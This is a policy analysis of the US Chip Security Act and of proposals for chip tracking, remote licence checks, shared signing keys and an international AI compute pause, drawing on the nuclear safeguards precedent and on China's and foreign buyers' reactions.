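BIS might not need the new Act to require a licence check in chip firmware. Another rule of construction preserves its existing powers, and it already attaches conditions to export licences, such as the January 2026 requirement that buyers in China screen their remote users. It could try to add the firmware check as another condition. The kill-switch rule would not prevent this, because it covers only what the new section directs.

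So the rule is better understood as a promise to manufacturers and foreign buyers than as a legal barrier. It still matters, because if Commerce required the thing Congress named, it would have to explain why to the members who made the promise.

The exclusion of chips that stay in the United States is much firmer, although the rule about them uses the same verb. The operative parts of the amendment cover only chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so no provision, including those on enhancements, applies to a GPU shipped from a warehouse in Texas to a data centre in Virginia. Commerce could use its discretion to make exported chips stoppable, but Congress would have to pass another law before it could do the same for domestic ones.

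### Into the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said the bill was "about winning the AI Arms Race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). In June Huizenga offered his revised text as an amendment to the House's version of the annual defence bill.

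The final stage before Senator Tim Scott's approval on 3 December took place mostly in private. The White House usually asks for changes at this point, but Eastland reported "minimal changes" to the Act and its two companion bills. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got a different chip bill removed from the package.

As of 4 December, Congress had neither published the final text nor passed the package. Eastland described the Act as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which fits the June amendment better than the 2025 bill. The Standard described a stricter law, under which chipmakers would have to track their processors and notify the government if they suspected forbidden users had them. The June text lets Commerce decide whether to require notification, since its final rule "may include" it. The published text will show which description is right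 and whether the kill-switch rule still includes the word "direct".

Passage looked likely. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group the Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing as high as 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Scott's approval, which came the day Marketplace published that estimate, should have raised the odds. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the package because he wants the defence spending and the money for the war in Iran. That is a good reason to expect him to sign, but it also means his signature would be little evidence of his view of chip tracking.

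### Ten more officials

The Act would add very little to BIS, the agency that would administer it. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would create enough extra work for ten full-time employees. At an average of $240,000 each a year, they would cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Congress would have to provide the money separately.

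The budget office expected the new staff to finish the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and write reports for Congress. These are the jobs of a regulator's head office, whereas a pause authority would need people to guard signing keys, issue renewals day and night, and visit data centres at short notice.

If the Act eventually covered a million GPUs with timing checks and 1% of them failed to reply in a given week, each of the ten officials would have 1,000 failures to investigate that week, on top of their other work. The June amendment would reduce the load because it directs Commerce to give companies a reasonable time to repair a faulty mechanism before anyone reports it. But Commerce would then rely on the companies to distinguish malfunctions from smuggling.

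IAPS estimated that a network of new landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the low end exceeds the $2.4 million for the ten salaries, which is the whole addition to BIS's budget, so manufacturers or their customers would have to run the network. Nvidia is already taking on some of this work. Besides requiring some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, it will visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there, according to CBS News.

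This is a sensible way to save public money on catching smugglers, but it weakens the idea that export enforcement builds institutions for a pause. Nvidia, whose sales a pause would damage, would gain the experience of running the checks, while BIS would mainly learn to review paperwork submitted by others.

### Foster's bill for 2027

Foster has wanted operating licences from the start. Before the 2025 bill appeared, he told Reuters that it would direct regulators to write rules on tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from booting up. For boot prevention, the bill included only a study, and by June 2026 a clause about kill switches had replaced it.

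Foster plans a separate bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify its operating licence before connecting, according to Infobae. A pause would need this function, which the Chip Security Act lacks. Foster said the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese spy had increased his colleagues' support, but he was referring to pressure on companies to verify location properly, not to the licence requirement.

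The new Congress will be friendlier to Foster, who will be in the majority when he introduces the bill. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join every Democrat. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two thirds of both chambers, which is 290 votes in a full House.

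The defence package could offer a way round those obstacles, as it did for the Chip Security Act, but the next one will not be ready until late 2027. The Chip Security Act took about nineteen months to go from introduction to final negotiations, even though almost no lawmakers openly opposed it. Operating licences will have more opponents, and manufacturers would still need to write and test the firmware after the bill passed.

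A licensing law limited to exports would, like the Chip Security Act, miss chips that stay in the United States. Foster seems to want something broader, because in his 2025 talk he imagined licence issuers refusing to renew Elon Musk's licences, and Musk's largest data centres are in the United States. Many members of Congress who want to switch off chips smuggled into China will object to giving anyone that power over chips in the United States.

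### How much computing power the Act could reach

Covered compute is the share of the world's AI computing power that a requirement applies to. For the Chip Security Act, it depends on how much of that power is outside the United States and how much of the power outside is on chips that leave the country after the requirement takes effect.

The American share of the world's AI computing power is uncertain, because companies do not publish full lists of their chips, but three quarters is a reasonable assumption. On that assumption, switching off every AI chip abroad would cut the world's AI computing power by at most one quarter, while Buterin's scheme is meant to cut it by 90 to 99%.

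The Act's coverage would reach one quarter at most, and only after a long time, because the Act does not apply to chips already in place. A Malaysian company that bought H100s in 2024 would not have to do anything about them unless it sold them to a new user or sent them to another country.

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power on the day the requirement starts, with 75 in the United States and 25 abroad, and none of it is covered. If the total doubles in a year and the shares stay the same, there are 200 units, 50 of them abroad. Half of those 50 are on old chips, so the requirement covers 25 of the 200 units, or 12.5%.

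In general, if *u* is the American share and *t* is the number of years since the requirement started, covered compute is (1 − *u*) × (1 − 2^−*t*). The formula assumes that old chips keep running and stay with the same owners. Retirements and resales would make coverage grow a little faster. The results for different American shares are:

| Years since the requirement started | US has half | US has three quarters | US has nine tenths |
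|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 25% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 19% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 44% | 22% | 9% |
| Eventually | 50% | 25% | 10% |

The conclusion depends little on the exact American share, because a 90% cut through exported chips alone would be possible only if the United States had a tenth of the world's computing power or less.

The clock in the table starts when the first chips are exported with a mechanism that can stop them working. The Act's basic requirement does not include such a mechanism. If Commerce added a licence check as an enhancement and used all the time allowed, the clock would start in December 2030.

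If computing power kept doubling every year, stopping a quarter of it would also set the world total back only five months. Developers with American data centres would be best placed to use those five months, because their chips would all still be running.

Excluding China further lowers the ceiling on the share of the world's AI computing power that the Act can reach. Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power and about a third of China's, which puts China's share of the world total near 9%. Much of China's computing power comes from Chinese-made chips, which the Act does not govern, and the smuggled chips are already there. New American chips will add little, since Nvidia has stopped selling even licensed H200s to China, and one of the companion bills would block sales of Blackwell-class chips there for at least 18 months. If the United States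 has 75% of the world's computing power and China has 9%, the Act can eventually reach at most the remaining 16%.

Those shares make it possible to compare different ways of widening the law. The table gives covered compute three years after a requirement starts, by which time old chips hold one eighth of the total:

| Chips that the requirement reaches | New chips only | New chips and all existing ones |
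|---|---|---|
| Outside the US and China | 14% | 16% |
| Everywhere except China | 80% | 91% |
| Everywhere | 88% | 100% |

Adding existing chips to an export-only law would gain two percentage points, while adding chips in the United States would gain 66. People who want the Act to lead to a pause would therefore do better to work on ending the domestic exclusion than on stronger location checks or updates for old chips abroad.

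American coverage alone would not be enough for Buterin's minimum cut of 90%, though. Leaving China out would allow a cut of 91% at most, and only if owners updated every existing chip elsewhere. If only new chips had the check, coverage outside China would take six and a half years to reach 90%, and a modest rise in China's share during that time would make the target unreachable.

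## Who would hold the signing keys

If Congress required a licence check on every chip that American companies design, at home and abroad, someone would still have to sign the licences. A government that signed alone could stop other countries' chips and exempt its own. This is the worry behind the entrenchment argument against starting with export features, which has three premises:

1. Export features answer to one government and a few American companies.
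2. A government rarely gives up a power that it can use selectively.
3. Rival governments will not accept a pause run by that government.

If all three hold, the path ends in American control over who may run AI chips. People who supported export features for the sake of a pause would have helped build that control without getting a pause.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is largely true of the features companies are building now. US law already lets the Commerce Department allow or block chip exports without asking Congress, as The Standard notes, and the Chip Security Act would let the department choose the tracking method. Nvidia's servers collect and check the data the chips report. Foreign governments have no formal role in setting the rules or checking the data. The AI Overwatch Act, a companion bill in the defence package, would give Congress a larger say over changes to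 export rules, but the power would stay within the US government.

Control over monitoring does not include control over whether chips run. Nvidia says its GPUs have no kill switch, so the United States does not yet have a licence key it could refuse to give up, and the argument depends on who would get the first one. Most proposals would give it to Washington or an American company. Reuters reported that Foster's 2025 plan tied the licences to US export controls. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, suggests that chips might regularly need a signature from the company that provides the computing power.

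Recent chip policy supports the second premise. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, while countries such as China and Russia remained barred. All others, including Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel (Fortune, 2025), faced caps that they could raise through special agreements with Washington. The Trump administration bargained more directly. The White House said it had relaxed restrictions on sales to China partly because China had eased its own limits on rare-earth magnets. It also imposed a 15% levy on certain AI chips sold to China, which Windows Central called the first of its kind. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell a more advanced chip to selected buyers there (Boak, 2025, *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*).

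An operating licence would be more useful for this kind of bargaining than an export licence. A government can bargain over an export licence only before the chip leaves, but with an operating licence that lasts six months, it could ask for something at each renewal for as long as the buyer used the chip. That makes the second premise more plausible for operating licences than for today's controls. The premise is still a claim about what governments usually do, and the history of nuclear inspections contains an important exception.

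The third premise is weaker than it looks because it depends on one government having to stop everybody's chips. China does distrust American chips, but the United States and China could each hold the licence key for chips on their own territory, agree to stop signing on the same day, and check that the other had stopped.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call a related arrangement a verification-based agreement. The chips supply evidence of what each state is doing, and a state that breaks the rules can expect the others to retaliate, probably by abandoning the rules too. American control over American chips would be compatible with such an agreement, because the United States would need that control to comply. China would have to trust the evidence that American chips had stopped, but not the American key.

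The two countries could also swap keys. Scher and Thiergart mention that a "counterparty", rather than a regulator, might sign a chip's licence, so China could sign for American chips and the United States for Chinese ones. Since the United States has far more AI computing power than China, China would be able to shut down far more of it. The Senate seems very unlikely to agree to that.

Neither arrangement helps countries that run American chips without holding a key. If the United States and China agreed to a pause, an American agency would enforce it on data centres in France or Malaysia through the licences it signs, whether or not the French or Malaysian government approved. The entrenchment argument applies fully to these countries, and shared keys would help them most.

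### Splitting a key

Threshold signing splits a key among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can sign together. The toy RSA key, with 7 as the secret number, shows how holders can sign without ever putting the key together. Suppose three bodies hold the numbers 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7. To sign the message 4:

1. The first body raises 4 to the power 1, which gives 4.
2. The second raises 4 to the power 2, which gives 16.
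3. The third raises 4 to the power 4, which gives 256, and divides by 33. The remainder is 25.
4. Anyone multiplies the three results, which gives 1,600, and divides by 33. The remainder is 16.

Signing with the whole key, 7, also gives 16, so the chip checks the signature as usual, and nobody needed to know the whole key. Real shares are very large random numbers, so a single share reveals nothing useful about the key.

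That version needs all three bodies to sign. To let any two of three sign, the designers can make the secret the height of a straight line at position 0. If the secret is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, the holders get the heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two heights determine the line and so the secret, but one height alone is consistent with every possible secret. To let any four of six sign, the designers would use a curve that takes four points to determine. The holders sign by combining partial signatures, as in the RSA example, without revealing their points.

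Foster spoke of splitting the key and then reassembling it. This is less safe because whoever ran the computer that reassembled the key could copy it and sign alone from then on.

A chip could instead check several ordinary signatures, as Buterin's would. Petrie suggested in 2024 that several regulators, or perhaps two thirds of an approved group, might sign each licence. The chip would then have to store a public key for each regulator, rather than the single key a threshold signature needs. But a threshold signature usually hides which holders took part. Separate signatures would suit a pause better because everyone could see who had signed a forbidden licence if one came to light.

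### Who could stop the chips

If a licence needs *k* signatures from *n* holders, then *n* − *k* + 1 holders can block it. In Foster's group, where any four of six can sign, two refusals leave four willing holders, which is enough. A third refusal leaves three, which is one too few. (Aarne and Petrie give the blocking number as *n* − *k*, which is one short.) The arrangements compare as follows:

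| Arrangement | Who can keep chips running | Who can stop them | What one permission covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government | That government | That government | Depends on the design |
| Foster's four of six | Any four countries | Any three countries | One chip |
| Buterin's three of three | All three bodies together | Any one body | Every chip |
| Any one of six | Any one country | All six together | Depends on the design |

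If there are *n* keyholders, the number needed to run the chips and the number needed to stop them always add up to *n* + 1. With six keyholders the total is seven, so a rule that lets fewer of them stop the chips requires more of them to keep the chips running.

If one government held the keys, the same people could stop every chip or exempt any of them. Foster's group would divide that power, but this would not reassure Washington. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea were members and refused to sign, American data centres would stop as their licences ran out, even if Congress objected. Because each licence names a chip, the three could also refuse licences only for chips in American data centres. If two countries wanted a pause and four did not, the four could keep every chip running.

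Aarne and Petrie expect powerful states to insist on a veto for this reason, and give the example of a voting majority that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one country. Foster's group could give the United States a veto by splitting the key into eight shares and requiring six to sign. The United States would hold three shares and the other five countries one each. Four countries could still issue a licence, but the United States would have to be one of them. Any three of the others could still block it. This scheme might do better in Congress, but worse with the scientists who told Foster how little they trust the US government.

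Buterin's three bodies could stop the chips most easily, since one refusal is enough, but they would also be the most likely to stop them by accident. If each holder independently had a 1% chance of being unable to sign in any given week, permissions expired weekly and nobody had spares, a single government would stop the chips by mistake about once every two years. Buterin's bodies would do so about every eight months, because any of the three could fail. A four-of-six scheme would do so about once in a thousand years, because three holders would have to fail in the same week. That last figure is much too optimistic, as a war or a shared software flaw could disable several holders together, but the ranking of the three arrangements would probably stay the same.

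Aarne and Petrie suggest that every key holder should have to sign a new set of rules, which might last three months, but that a majority could extend the existing set. A single country could then block a change without stopping the world's chips. However, after everyone had agreed to stricter rules, a few holders might secretly extend the old ones for their own data centres. To prevent this, each holder could keep its key in a device that numbers every signature and will not produce two that conflict, though Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

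Another option is to keep the veto, so that AI development could continue only with the consent of every major state. A state's refusal would do less damage if chips that run hospital software could fall back on a fixed set of permitted uses.

Another of their options, which corresponds to the last row of the table, requires a licence from only one of several states. This protects chip owners best, because the United States could not stop a French data centre while France was willing to sign. However, it is the worst option for protecting a pause, because a state could sign for its own military laboratory.

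### The firmware key

Sharing the licence key achieves little while one company holds the firmware key. In Petrie's 2024 design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer can replace it. Suppose six countries share the licence key, a pause is under way, and version 8 of Nvidia's firmware checks the licences. A government that wanted to exempt one of its laboratories could do so in four steps:

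1. It persuades or orders Nvidia to write version 9, which is the same except that it contains a different public key or no licence check at all.
2. Nvidia signs version 9 with its firmware key.
3. The laboratory installs it on 50,000 chips. Secure boot accepts it because the signature is genuine, and rollback protection accepts it because 9 is higher than 8.
4. The chips run without any licence from the six countries.

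The other five countries would still have their shares of the licence key, but those shares would no longer affect the laboratory's chips. The US government is best placed to bring this about because Nvidia is an American company, and China could do the same with chips from a Chinese manufacturer.

The firmware key is less useful for stopping other people's chips, since their owners would have to install the new version. But it is dangerous when combined with a veto. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state could find a way round the check on its own chips and then refuse to sign for anyone else's. A government that controlled both the manufacturer and a blocking share would not need a way round, because it could remove the check from its own chips with an update and then withhold its signature from everyone else.

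One remedy is to share control of the updates too. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, the factory puts the participating governments' public keys into a separate security processor next to the AI chip, which accepts only updates that all of those governments have signed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a looser version in which *k* of *n* parties approve each update. Governments would probably have far less code to review than if they approved all of Nvidia's firmware. But if engineers found a flaw in the licence check, several governments would have to examine and sign the fix before any owner could install it, and attackers could use the flaw in the meantime.

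Another remedy is to move the licence check from the firmware into the chip's circuits. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip. Each block checks licences independently and uses random numbers to reject old ones. If the circuits also contained the licensing group's public keys, a firmware update could not replace those keys. The group would then have to trust the people who design and make the chips, because a manufacturer could produce a special batch without the blocks, so inspectors would need access to the factory.

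Attestation would help less than either. The six countries could ask every chip to sign a hash of its firmware, which would reveal version 9 on any chip that returned a true hash. But the laboratory's chips would not respond, and its government could say that they had been lost in transit. Nvidia's current GPUs have neither security blocks nor a processor that gets its updates from a group of governments. If a licence check were delivered to them as ordinary firmware, Nvidia and whoever could give it orders would therefore have final control over it, even if a treaty gave the licence key to six countries.

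### Building chips for a handover

If BIS issued the first operating licences, a few early design choices would determine whether it could later transfer that job to an international group without everyone having to buy new chips.

The chip should support more than one signing authority. It could store a list of public keys and the number of signatures it requires. At first it would list only BIS's key and require one signature. Later it could list six keys and require signatures from four of them.

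The number of required signatures should only be able to rise. Chips could store it in the same kind of memory that records the oldest firmware version they accept. Once it had gone from one to four, no later president could return to signing alone. Aarne and Petrie think that most rules restricting future rules would be very hard to write precisely, but a number that cannot fall is one of the easy cases. A firmware update must not be able to override the number, so the firmware-key problem has to be solved first.

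Existing chips might not have enough memory to store six public keys. A public key in a common modern scheme takes 256 bits, so six take 1,536, which is probably more than a chip's spare fuses could hold. Some existing chips might have room for a single 256-bit hash of the list of keys, with the list itself stored elsewhere, but it would be better to start with new chips.

The new group should make new keys instead of taking over BIS's key, because BIS could keep a copy and nobody could prove that it hadn't. As its last act, BIS should sign the new list, after which chips would reject its old key. The group should also replace its keys when its members change, because enough former holders with old shares could still sign together.

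BIS's key could also have an expiry date. For example, if chips would reject any licence signed by BIS alone after 2031, governments would have a deadline for agreeing on a successor. The designers would have to choose what the chips do if governments miss that deadline. If the chips stop, any country that can hold out longer than the others could use the shutdown as a powerful threat. If they run without a licence, everyone who dislikes licensing has a reason to let the talks fail.

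These choices need not require much new hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a device that could let the chip's owner, a group of states or someone in between set the rules. Petrie points out that firmware and more secure hardware could use licences with the same structure, so a later issuer could take over the same application process. But BIS needs none of this to catch smugglers, so it would happen only if legislators or allied governments asked for it before the first licence-checking chips left the factory.

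### Does licensing force the question?

Foster responds to the entrenchment argument by saying that the ability to issue licences "forces that discussion" about who should issue them. Allied governments can put off the question as long as nobody can switch off a chip remotely. Once the United States proposes licences, they must either let an American president decide whether their data centres run or demand a share of the decision. Foster thinks they will demand a share, and that their place in the chip supply chain lets them insist on it.

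The allies could apply pressure by refusing to supply or service ASML's lithography machines, but this would reduce the production of new chips only over months and years. A government that refused to renew operating licences could stop existing chips within weeks or months. The allies would be in the strongest position before they had installed many licensed chips, so they would need to bargain while licensing was still a proposal. Infobae's account of the bill that Foster plans for 2027 doesn't include who would sign the licences, and the allies can't bargain over a share in the key until someone offers one.

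Hardly anyone seems to have published a direct defence or criticism of Foster's answer, but other writers on chip licences have taken relevant positions. O'Gara and colleagues come closest to supporting him. They assume that democratic nations would jointly set the rules for large-scale AI computing, and they argue that being able to enforce rules through licences would give countries more reason to cooperate, because each could be more confident that the others were complying. Aarne and Petrie make a related argument about their own devices. They argue that because the United States already controls chip exports heavily, technology that lets other states take part could make that control more multilateral.

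The best evidence against Foster is that people can propose licences without asking who would hold the keys. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents its regular authorisations as a supplement to export controls that would make smuggled chips less useful. Someone could support that and be content for the United States to sign the licences. Buterin's objection to controls that trust one side and not the other applies to Foster's group as well. Even if six democracies shared the key fairly among themselves, China would still face an off-switch held by the other side.

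Foster is probably right that allies would object to a licence key held only in Washington, but their objections are much less likely to lead to shared custody. Allies might settle for promises that the United States would never refuse them licences, as buyers of American weapons often settle for similar promises, or they might buy fewer American chips.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States has handed over a power of this kind before. In the mid-1950s it began exporting research reactors and enriched uranium under agreements with each buyer. These usually let American inspectors check that the buyer was not using the reactors or uranium to make weapons. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, lets the agency take over such checks if the countries concerned ask. In 1963 Japan, the United States and the IAEA signed an agreement under which the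 agency's inspectors replaced the American ones. Many other buyers followed over the next decade. This is a counterexample to the second premise, because Washington gave up checks that it could have used selectively.

Several things made it possible. The agency already existed, and the United States, which had proposed it, trusted it. Buyers often found international inspectors easier to accept than those of a foreign power. The United States also gained, because Britain, Canada and other countries were starting to sell reactors, and common inspections made it harder for them to win orders by imposing weaker checks. The Soviet Union, which had opposed the agency's inspections, began to support them in 1963. The United States had also offered some of its own facilities for inspection, beginning with four small reactors in 1962 and a commercial power station in Massachusetts in 1964.

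American officials withheld a good deal of control from the agency. The agreements generally suspended the American right to inspect rather than abolishing it, so the right could revive if the agency's inspections ended. Washington also let Euratom, the atomic energy community of six Western European countries, carry out its own inspections. The United States continued to decide who got its fuel.

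Fuel is the closest thing a reactor has to a compute licence, because the reactor stops unless it is refuelled regularly. The IAEA was inspecting the American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, when India tested a nuclear device made at other facilities in 1974. In 1978 Congress passed a law that led the United States to stop sending fuel to Tarapur, even though the inspections there continued. The IAEA had no say in that decision. France took over the supply in 1982.

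This precedent suggests that the United States might one day hand over location checks, the chip register and data-centre visits to an international body, since these resemble inspections. Congress could make that easier by copying the clause in the IAEA's statute and allowing Commerce to accept the body's checks in place of its own. The precedent gives much less reason to expect the United States to hand over the licence key, which resembles the fuel supply.

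It is also unlikely to bind the United States itself. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons must accept inspections of all their peaceful nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, do not have to. An American agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1980, allows inspections of civilian sites, but the United States can exclude any site it considers important to national security. The agency has inspected only a few.

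Nuclear non-proliferation could make progress while exempting the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, because its purpose was to stop other countries from joining them. An AI pause could not make progress that way, because if it exempted the United States and China, it would cover perhaps 16% of the world's AI computing power.

Proposals that borrow from the nuclear regime tend to keep this division. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement among the states that make the most advanced chips. Members could sell other countries chips with limited connections, which are hard to combine into a cluster large enough for frontier training. They could also build in multiparty control, so that starting a frontier training run would require several parties' signatures. Members could bind themselves as well as their customers by requiring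 multiparty control on their own chips.

The nuclear handover was also slow. Eight years passed between the first American agreements and the one with Japan, and another seven passed before the treaty took effect in 1970. In arguing for a pause, Buterin supposes that human-level AI might be three years away.

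## Resistance from China, foreign buyers and industry

Washington could hand over its nuclear inspections partly because buyers of reactors preferred international inspectors to American ones. Buyers of AI chips may prefer no inspection at all, and export features could then make a pause harder to reach. This backlash argument has three premises:

1. Foreign buyers treat tracking as a backdoor, meaning a hidden way for an outsider to get into a system.
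2. They turn to chips without it, which shrinks covered compute.
3. Opponents in the United States win concessions in return for accepting tracking, and those concessions close off the next step.

The third premise alone could defeat the incremental plan, even if every foreign buyer accepted tracking. The first two matter only together, because a buyer who complains but still orders the chips does not reduce covered compute.

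### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States barred sales of its better chips there. Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20 and to supply documents. The notice said it did so because American lawmakers had called for tracking on exported chips and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

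The regulator published no evidence that the H20 contained a tracker or an off-switch, and Nvidia denied that it had any backdoor. The episode still supports the first premise well. The Chip Security Act was eleven weeks old and far from becoming law, yet the regulator cited lawmakers' calls for tracking as a reason to question a chip already on the market. It also treated location tracking and remote shutdown as one danger. Explaining that a timing check cannot stop a chip won't reassure a regulator who expects remote shutdown to come next, as supporters of the incremental plan hope it will.

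Chinese purchases of Nvidia's chips soon fell. In August, according to press reports, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia told some suppliers to stop work on it. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. That month Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, announced a series of new chips planned through 2028. In October Huang said Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

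### What else kept Nvidia out of China

Two other causes had the same effect, and both were older than the tracking bill. The first was the American export bans. In 2022 the United States barred Nvidia's best chips, in 2023 the versions Nvidia had since made for China, and in April 2025 the H20. None of these decisions involved tracking, and they probably explain most of the fall that Huang described.

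The second was Beijing's wish to replace foreign chips. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and its antitrust regulator opened an investigation of Nvidia in December 2024, five months before the Chip Security Act appeared. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. That order fits a policy of building up domestic chipmakers, but fear of American controls could also explain it.

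A change in American policy offers a partial test of whether US export bans were the only obstacle to Nvidia's sales in China. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* reported a 25% fee for the US government. Analysts immediately doubted that Beijing would let companies buy the chips, TRT World reported. By August 2026 Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard. In November the company said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*.

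The fee and the licence conditions may have put some buyers off, but Beijing's own choices probably mattered more. The test can't show whether Beijing was protecting Huawei or guarding against tracking, but one exchange suggests that it was not very frightened of the chips themselves. *外媒称60万块英伟达高级芯片即将被送往中国大陆，外交部回应* (孟, 2026) reports that on 9 November a journalist asked the foreign ministry about a Reuters report that 600,000 advanced Nvidia chips were in Hong Kong and that the mainland was approving them. The spokesman referred the journalist to the relevant departments. If the Reuters report was right, Beijing was willing to let in about as many chips as smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025, which a government convinced of a backdoor would be unlikely to do.

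Chinese companies seem even less worried. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, servers containing Blackwell chips reportedly turned up in Shanghai in 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. The shipment came months after the regulator had questioned Nvidia. Blackwell is the first generation on which Fleet Intelligence supports signed proof of identity, so the eventual owners either didn't mind that or planned to keep the machines away from anyone who might ask for a signature.

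Beijing's official complaints in 2026 have been about export controls. In July it denounced the plan to put the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills into the defence package (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). After the November rule on remote access, the foreign ministry spoke of "economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Neither ministry mentioned tracking in these statements.

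China's government had apparently not responded publicly to Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement by 4 December. Some Chinese coverage was calm. *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), posted by a technology news account on the portal Phoenix (凤凰网), tells readers not to mistake the software for a built-in GPS locator or a remote shutdown system.

Tracking has probably made little difference to how many American chips China buys. It gave Chinese officials an argument to use with their own companies against buying them, but they had others. The larger obstacle to a pause may come later, because China's internet regulator has publicly called remote shutdown of chips a security risk. Any Chinese negotiator who wanted to accept operating licences would have to explain what had changed. That would be much easier if China held the licence key for chips on its own territory.

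### Buyers in other countries

Malaysia has cooperated with the November rule despite having reasons to oppose it. The rule names it as a smuggling risk, and its data centres have attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply two days after Washington announced the rule. On 1 December he asked the US for a list of importers so that customs officials could see whether equipment later moved on. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

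This is good evidence against the first premise, but a minister could want a list of importers and still dislike a timing check. The list would give the Malaysian government information about chips in Malaysia, while the check might give that information to an American company or agency.

Malaysia's rules provide slight evidence for the second premise. Data centres will have to declare only the GPUs that US export controls cover, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Johari meant this as reassurance, but it gives operators who dislike paperwork a reason to buy other chips. The alternatives are weaker chips or Chinese ones. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. Few operators who also want Nvidia chips would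 take that risk.

Cloud companies have mostly complained about losing Chinese customers. The quote "It will definitely hurt business" heads *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026), a report on Nvidia's demand that foreign cloud providers earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. These providers would lose the same business even if nobody tracked their chips.

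International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with a hub in Malaysia, reacted more directly to tracking. Its sales chief, Richard Rudometkin, complained to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the US rules risked "vilifying an entire region" and added a layer of compliance for honest customers. He was much more positive about Fleet Intelligence, saying that if promising to install it would help his customers get approval, "then, by all means, we're going to do it".

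He is one American salesman, but the bargain he describes is the main reply to the backlash argument. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, argues that if officials can't tell where chips go, they have to choose between blocking sales to whole regions and tolerating smuggling. Blocking sales pushes other countries towards Chinese suppliers. Tracking would let officials approve sales to trusted partners with more confidence, so American chips might end up in more places.

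The logic is sound, but buyers gain only if officials relax the rules, and so far they have tightened them. Under the November rule, a Malaysian company that installs tracking still needs an export licence, although its records might help the application. Nvidia can also offer rewards of its own. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region would have to join Nvidia's monitoring programme to become official partners. Some companies that sell tracking also back the Chip Security Act, but they would benefit from a law that requires tracking.

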